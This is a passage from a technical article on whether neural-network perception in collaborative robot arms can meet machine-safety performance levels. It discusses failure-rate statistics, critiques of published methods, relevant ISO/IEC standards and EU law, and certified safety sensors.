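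Finally, the monitor itself can fail. If its program crashes, it sends no alarms, so the controller must not treat the absence of an alarm as confirmation that perception is reliable. The monitor should instead send that confirmation in a time-stamped message with every frame, and the robot should brake when a message is missing or late. If the controller waits 0.1 seconds for a missing message, the wait counts towards the reaction time and adds 0.26 metres to the required distance in the example.

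Parma and colleagues' controller brakes as hard as it can when it finds no safe command. But if the calculation takes longer than the 2-millisecond cycle, the controller repeats the previous command. This happened in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. A single repetition is harmless because an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels only 2 mm in one cycle, but a long series would not be, so the controller needs a limit on consecutive repetitions.

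A monitor can also keep running but report low uncertainty for every frame, for example because a software update has disconnected it from the camera. Its messages would still arrive regularly, so they would not reveal the fault. At every start-up, the engineer can feed the monitor a recorded image with a known fault and check that it raises an alarm. A separate laser scanner can stop the arm when anything comes very close, even if the network and its monitor have failed.

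## Showing that the system is safe enough

Before a company can put the arm beside workers, it has to show that the functions protecting them fail rarely enough. Machine safety standards express this as the probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH). Engineers developed the measure for relays, processors and other parts that wear out or break, and it is difficult to apply to a neural network that works as designed but gets the position of a worker's hand wrong.

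### Performance levels

ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function, such as stopping the arm when a person comes too close, from performance level a to level e.

| Performance level | PFH | Average time between failures at the highest permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
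| e | below 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

According to Electronic Specifier, the required level depends on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid it. An arm holding a blade could seriously injure the worker, who reaches into its path all day. If the worker can usually pull away in time, the standard's risk graph leads to level d, and otherwise to level e. Thumm and colleagues report that collaborative applications commonly aim for level d. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made level d the default, and the 2025 edition is more explicit about individual safety functions.

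Reaching a level requires more than a low PFH. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that, under the standard, the level also depends on the system's architecture, called its category, and on how long its components last before a dangerous failure. It also depends on the share of dangerous faults that self-tests detect and on the protection against one cause disabling several components at once. A Category 2 system has a single channel, which it tests regularly. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, so the system usually needs two channels.

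The PFH limit applies to the whole safety function, so the failure rates of its parts add up. If a sensor contributes 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, the controller 0.5 × 10⁻⁷ and the robot's stopping function 4 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within level d.

### Three million hours without a failure

A rate of 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour means one in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous operation. A dangerous failure is a loss of protection, and an accident also requires a person in the arm's path, so the rate is not the same as one tolerated accident in 114 years, which is how Baek and Kröger interpret it. The rate is also an average, so a robot that runs continuously for 20 years has a 16 per cent chance of at least one dangerous failure, and 1,000 such robots would together have one about every six weeks.

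Suppose a company wants to demonstrate this rate by testing alone. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent:

$$T = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3 \text{ million hours}$$

That is 342 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 3.4 years for 100 robots. If one dangerous failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 4.7 million hours. Retraining the network restarts the count, because the new version may make different mistakes.

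Hardware engineers rarely need tests to estimate a device's failure rate, because they can calculate it from the known failure rates of its components. There is no comparable data on the mistakes of a perception network.

### One bad frame in 6,000

Baek and Kröger propose a short cut that converts violations of a safety limit directly into an hourly rate:

$$\text{PFH} = N_d \cdot f_p \cdot 3600$$

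They define $N_d$ as the number of incidents that violate the limit, and $f_p$ is the camera's frame rate. At 30 frames a second, $f_p \cdot 3600$ is 108,000, so a single violation would give a rate of 108,000 failures per hour whether the recording lasted three minutes or a year.

The formula makes sense only if $N_d$ is the share of frames that violate the limit. Each simulated recording in their experiments had 6,000 frames, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds of video. One bad frame in 6,000 then corresponds to

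$$\frac{1}{6000} \times 108{,}000 = 18 \text{ per hour}$$

A rate of 18 bad frames an hour is 18 million times the upper limit of level d, which is 10⁻⁶ per hour. Even if the recording had no bad frames and all 6,000 frames were independent, the true share could be as high as 3 in 6,000 at 95 per cent confidence, or 54 bad frames an hour. To stay below the limit, the system would have to produce fewer than one bad frame in 108 billion.

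A larger problem is that the formula counts the wrong events. In Baek and Kröger's system, a violation occurs when the measured distance, after allowing for its uncertainty, is too short, and the arm stops. A worker who leans in close therefore causes a violation even when the perception and the stop both work. A dangerous failure occurs when the worker is too close and the system doesn't detect it. To count such failures, an engineer needs the true distance, for example from a motion-capture system.

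The failure rate is not proportional to the tracking uncertainty, so Baek and Kröger's conclusion that the uncertainty must fall by at least two orders of magnitude does not follow from the formula. Suppose the robot leaves a margin of 200 mm and the position errors are normally distributed. With a standard deviation of 100 mm, the error exceeds the margin in the dangerous direction on about 2,500 frames an hour, but with 29 mm it does so less than once in a million hours. Under these assumptions, reducing the uncertainty by a factor of 3.5 would be enough. However, nobody could confirm that the errors follow a normal distribution so far into the tail, where a single hidden hand can matter more than billions of ordinary frames.

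### Correlated frames and simulated contacts

Successive frames are not independent, so Baek and Kröger's formula counts a hand hidden for two seconds as 60 failures instead of one, which makes failures look too frequent. But treating the frames as independent when calculating confidence limits makes the evidence look too strong.

Thumm and colleagues correct for this by reducing the number of test predictions $N$ to an effective number:

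$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{2L}, \qquad L = 1 + 2\sum_{l\ge1}\rho_l$$

Here $\rho_l$ is the correlation between a failure in one prediction and a failure $l$ steps later. The denominator includes a factor of 2 because their dataset contains two interleaved versions of each recording. If the correlation were 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and so on, $L$ would be 19, and 38,000 predictions would count as only 1,000. If none of them failed, the upper limit on the failure probability would be 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, instead of 0.008 per cent.

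They also separate a wrong prediction from a dangerous failure:

$$\text{PFH} = N_h \cdot P(F) \cdot P(D \mid F)$$

$N_h$ is the number of safety checks per hour, which is 900,000 because the controller checks its plan every 4 milliseconds. $P(F)$ is the probability that at least one joint lies outside its predicted sphere. $P(D \mid F)$ is the probability that the robot then touches the person even though the check has approved its movement.

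To estimate $P(D \mid F)$, Thumm and colleagues replayed the failed predictions in a simulation. They placed the person at random positions and angles within 10 metres of a robot that was moving objects, and repeated this 265 billion times. With separately calibrated spheres, four placements led to contact. At the confidence they required, this gives an upper limit on $P(D \mid F)$ of about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹, so the calculation is

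$$900{,}000 \times 0.013 \times 8.1\times10^{-11} \approx 9.5\times10^{-7}$$

| Method | Simulated contacts | Upper limit on PFH |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case motion | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, separate limit for each joint and time | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Conformal, one limit for the whole prediction | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Predicted scatter without calibration | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

Thumm and colleagues state these limits with 99.999 per cent confidence. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour at that confidence by testing alone would take 11.5 million failure-free hours. Their method is much sounder than Baek and Kröger's, because it counts contacts instead of alarms and allows for correlated predictions.

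The result depends heavily on the simulated workplace, where the person is in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. At a shared bench, the person might be in its path for 46 minutes, 20 times as long. If contacts also became 20 times as frequent, the limit for the separately calibrated spheres would rise to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, which is level a. All the movements also came from one test person. The 265 billion placements vary where that person stands but add no new movements.

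Even without these problems, 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ uses up 95 per cent of what level d allows, leaving only 5 per cent for faults in the cameras, computer, controller and brakes. Thumm and colleagues call their bound necessary but not sufficient for level d. Their system has a single channel and no redundant hardware, so it can't meet Category 3 on its own.

### Broken parts and wrong answers

The ADAR One, an ultrasonic safety sensor from the Norwegian company Sonair, shows what a PFH normally describes. The *ADAR One user manual* lists 2,801 dangerous faults per billion hours that the sensor's self-tests detect, and 150 that they don't. The self-tests therefore detect 95 per cent of dangerous faults, and the undetected ones give the PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷.

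These are faults inside the device, and they don't show whether a working sensor can detect a person. Sonair tested that separately with a cylinder 70 mm wide to represent a leg and one 155 mm wide to represent a torso, each covered with two layers of corduroy. It warns that fur and other very soft materials can absorb the sound, and requires extra tests wherever people might wear them.

A network can miss a gloved hand even when all the hardware is working. The mistake is systematic, so it will recur whenever the same conditions return, in every robot that uses the same network. The hourly rate of such mistakes therefore depends on how often workers wear such gloves as well as on the robot. Hardware self-tests will not detect the mistake, and a second computer running a copy of the network will miss the same hand.

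Suppose a network misses one hand in 10,000, and the worker reaches into the arm's path 60 times an hour. The network would then miss 0.006 reaches an hour. If each miss leaves the worker unprotected, that is 6,000 times the level d limit of 10⁻⁶ an hour. A monitor that caught five out of six misses, the share of classification errors detected in Baek's robot test, would still leave 0.001 an hour, or 1,000 times the limit. To meet the limit, the network and monitor together could miss only one reach in 60 million.

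Functional safety standards rely mainly on careful design, review and testing to deal with systematic faults. An engineer can trace a requirement in ordinary software to the lines of code that fulfil it, but cannot do this for a neural network requirement such as "detect a gloved hand", because that ability is spread over many of the network's weights.

### What standards and law require

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard that underlies much of machine safety, had no provisions for AI or learning systems when *AI at work* (2021) reviewed it. A 2020 international report on trustworthy AI was little help for safety-critical functions because it referred readers to conventional safeguards such as light barriers.

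ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, 2024), was a first attempt to close the gap. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI tools for developing safety functions. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance, not mandatory requirements (Nemko Digital).

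Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a project page from the Serbian standards institute ISS. In October 2026, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described TS 22440 as under development and reported that no finished standard existed for AI in safety-critical systems.

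The hydrogen paper also explains how the existing guidance classifies AI by its role, using six usage levels. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function. At level D, it is not part of the safety function and can't affect it, because the designers have separated the two sufficiently. Engineers can then use existing methods to reduce the risk. At the bench, a network that only chooses which tool to hand over could be at level D if a separate system prevents dangerous contact. A network that decides whether a hand is far enough away for the arm to continue would be at level A1.

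ISO 10218:2025 requires integrators to show that a robot's safety functions are reliable enough, using ISO 13849-1 or the parallel standard IEC 62061. An integrator who uses a network for speed and separation monitoring therefore faces the PFH problem.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys ways to assess it. Part 2, a standard from 2023, describes how to use formal methods, which include the verifiers discussed earlier. ISO and IEC also began a third part on statistical methods, which would be closer to testing disturbed copies of an image. These documents can help an engineer state and check a robustness property, but a robust network can still be wrong, so meeting them doesn't establish a performance level.

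The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This clearly covers a network that continues to learn at the bench, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose weights are fixed before delivery. A manufacturer should settle that with the assessment body before designing the system.

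The AI Act, (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a machine, that needs an independent assessment. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The version adopted in 2024 applied these rules to such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers should check the current text before planning around either date. Neither law sets a maximum hourly rate for a network's mistakes.

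### What companies certified in 2026

On 29 June 2026, the certification company exida confirmed in its *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026) that Sonair's ADAR One meets level d in Category 2. It issued the certificate under the old Machinery Directive.

The sensor sends out ultrasonic pulses and measures how long the echoes take to return. It works out the direction of each echo from small differences in when it reaches the microphones. It then builds a set of points in space and switches off its safety output if any point lies inside a protected zone. None of these steps requires a neural network, and Sonair's *2D sees a slice* describes the processing as deterministic.

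An engineer can't rely on the certificate for Sonair's sensor to cover a hand that reaches in alone, and a shared bench would need that coverage. The smallest body part in Sonair's tests is a leg at least 70 mm wide, and most wrists are narrower than that. The sensor can still stop the robot arm when a person steps too close. The required separation distance increases with the sensor's response time, which is at least 112 milliseconds and can rise to 539 milliseconds with more cautious settings.

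Sensory Robotics, a company in Cincinnati, announced in June that its SR-1 had reached level d in Category 3, with a PFH of 1.73 × 10⁻⁷. According to Vision Systems Design's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026), the SR-1 measures distances with light pulses, slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it if they come too close. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that Underwriters Laboratories (UL) validated the SR-1. UL's certification also covers what happens when a sensor or controller fails, according to University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026).

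The role of neural networks in the SR-1 is less clear. Sensory Robotics' launch announcement doesn't mention them. In an interview in fineeng.eu's *COMPETITIVE ADVANTAGE*, chief operating officer Mark Gagas says the system can ignore known vehicles while still protecting people. To tell them apart, it could use a network, a marker on the vehicle or a comparison with the vehicle's expected position. The company also plans to use university research on predicting human motion, but in its SR-Insight platform, which Gagas describes as analytics.

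A third product, the MR-1 arm from Mantis Robotics, is promoted more for its use of AI. Werner reports in *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* that the company obtained certification for the arm under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, and that it promotes its technology as "Physical AI". *Fenceless MR-1 Robot Sets New Benchmark for Human-Robot Safety* describes AI that gives the arm a three-dimensional picture of its surroundings. The certified safety function might include this AI or work independently of it, so the MR-1 is not yet evidence that a neural network has reached level d.

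### Inside the safety function or beside it

Some engineers would keep learned models out of safety functions. In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026), Michael Bearman accepts that AI can make warehouses more productive but argues that it should not be responsible for safety. The technical case for this position is strong today. Sonair can state the smallest object its sensor detects, test that limit with a cylinder and list the materials that cause trouble, but the developer of a pose network can't give a similarly short list of everything that might make the network miss a wrist.

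Others accept AI when it runs alongside a conventional safeguard. In the hydrogen paper, an AI system predicts how leaking gas will spread and helps operators understand the danger, while an independent emergency shutdown uses conventional safety logic. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, recommends a similar division for robots. In New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety*, he describes Sonair's sensor as a certified layer that "sits beneath any camera, AI stack, or motion system".

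A third group wants to make learned perception itself certifiable. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation* outlines how image networks could measure the separation between people and robots. Thumm and colleagues work on the statistical evidence, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work on the hardware. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to translate written safety rules into conditions that a computer can check, and run perception and control in parallel on two processors. They aim to reach level d in Category 3 with inexpensive hardware.

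Redundant hardware would address the weakness that Thumm and colleagues acknowledge in their system, because one processor could keep working if the other failed. It wouldn't prevent systematic mistakes that both processors make. A second channel with a different kind of sensor, such as ultrasound or a laser scanner, would be more likely to detect a gloved hand that the network misses.

A network with fixed weights normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image. The harder problem is predicting its output for images that nobody has tested. Huang and colleagues instead describe the underlying conflict as one between probabilistic AI and standards that require deterministic behaviour.

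Keeping the network outside the safety function also limits its benefits. Suppose a certified scanner stops the arm whenever a person comes within 1 metre. Even a network that tracks the wrist precisely can't let the arm continue at 0.6 metres, because the scanner has already stopped it. If the designers let the network override the scanner, the network becomes part of the safety function and has to meet the required performance level.

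A network or robustness monitor that can only make the arm slow down earlier does not have to meet this requirement, as long as the scanner alone gives enough protection.
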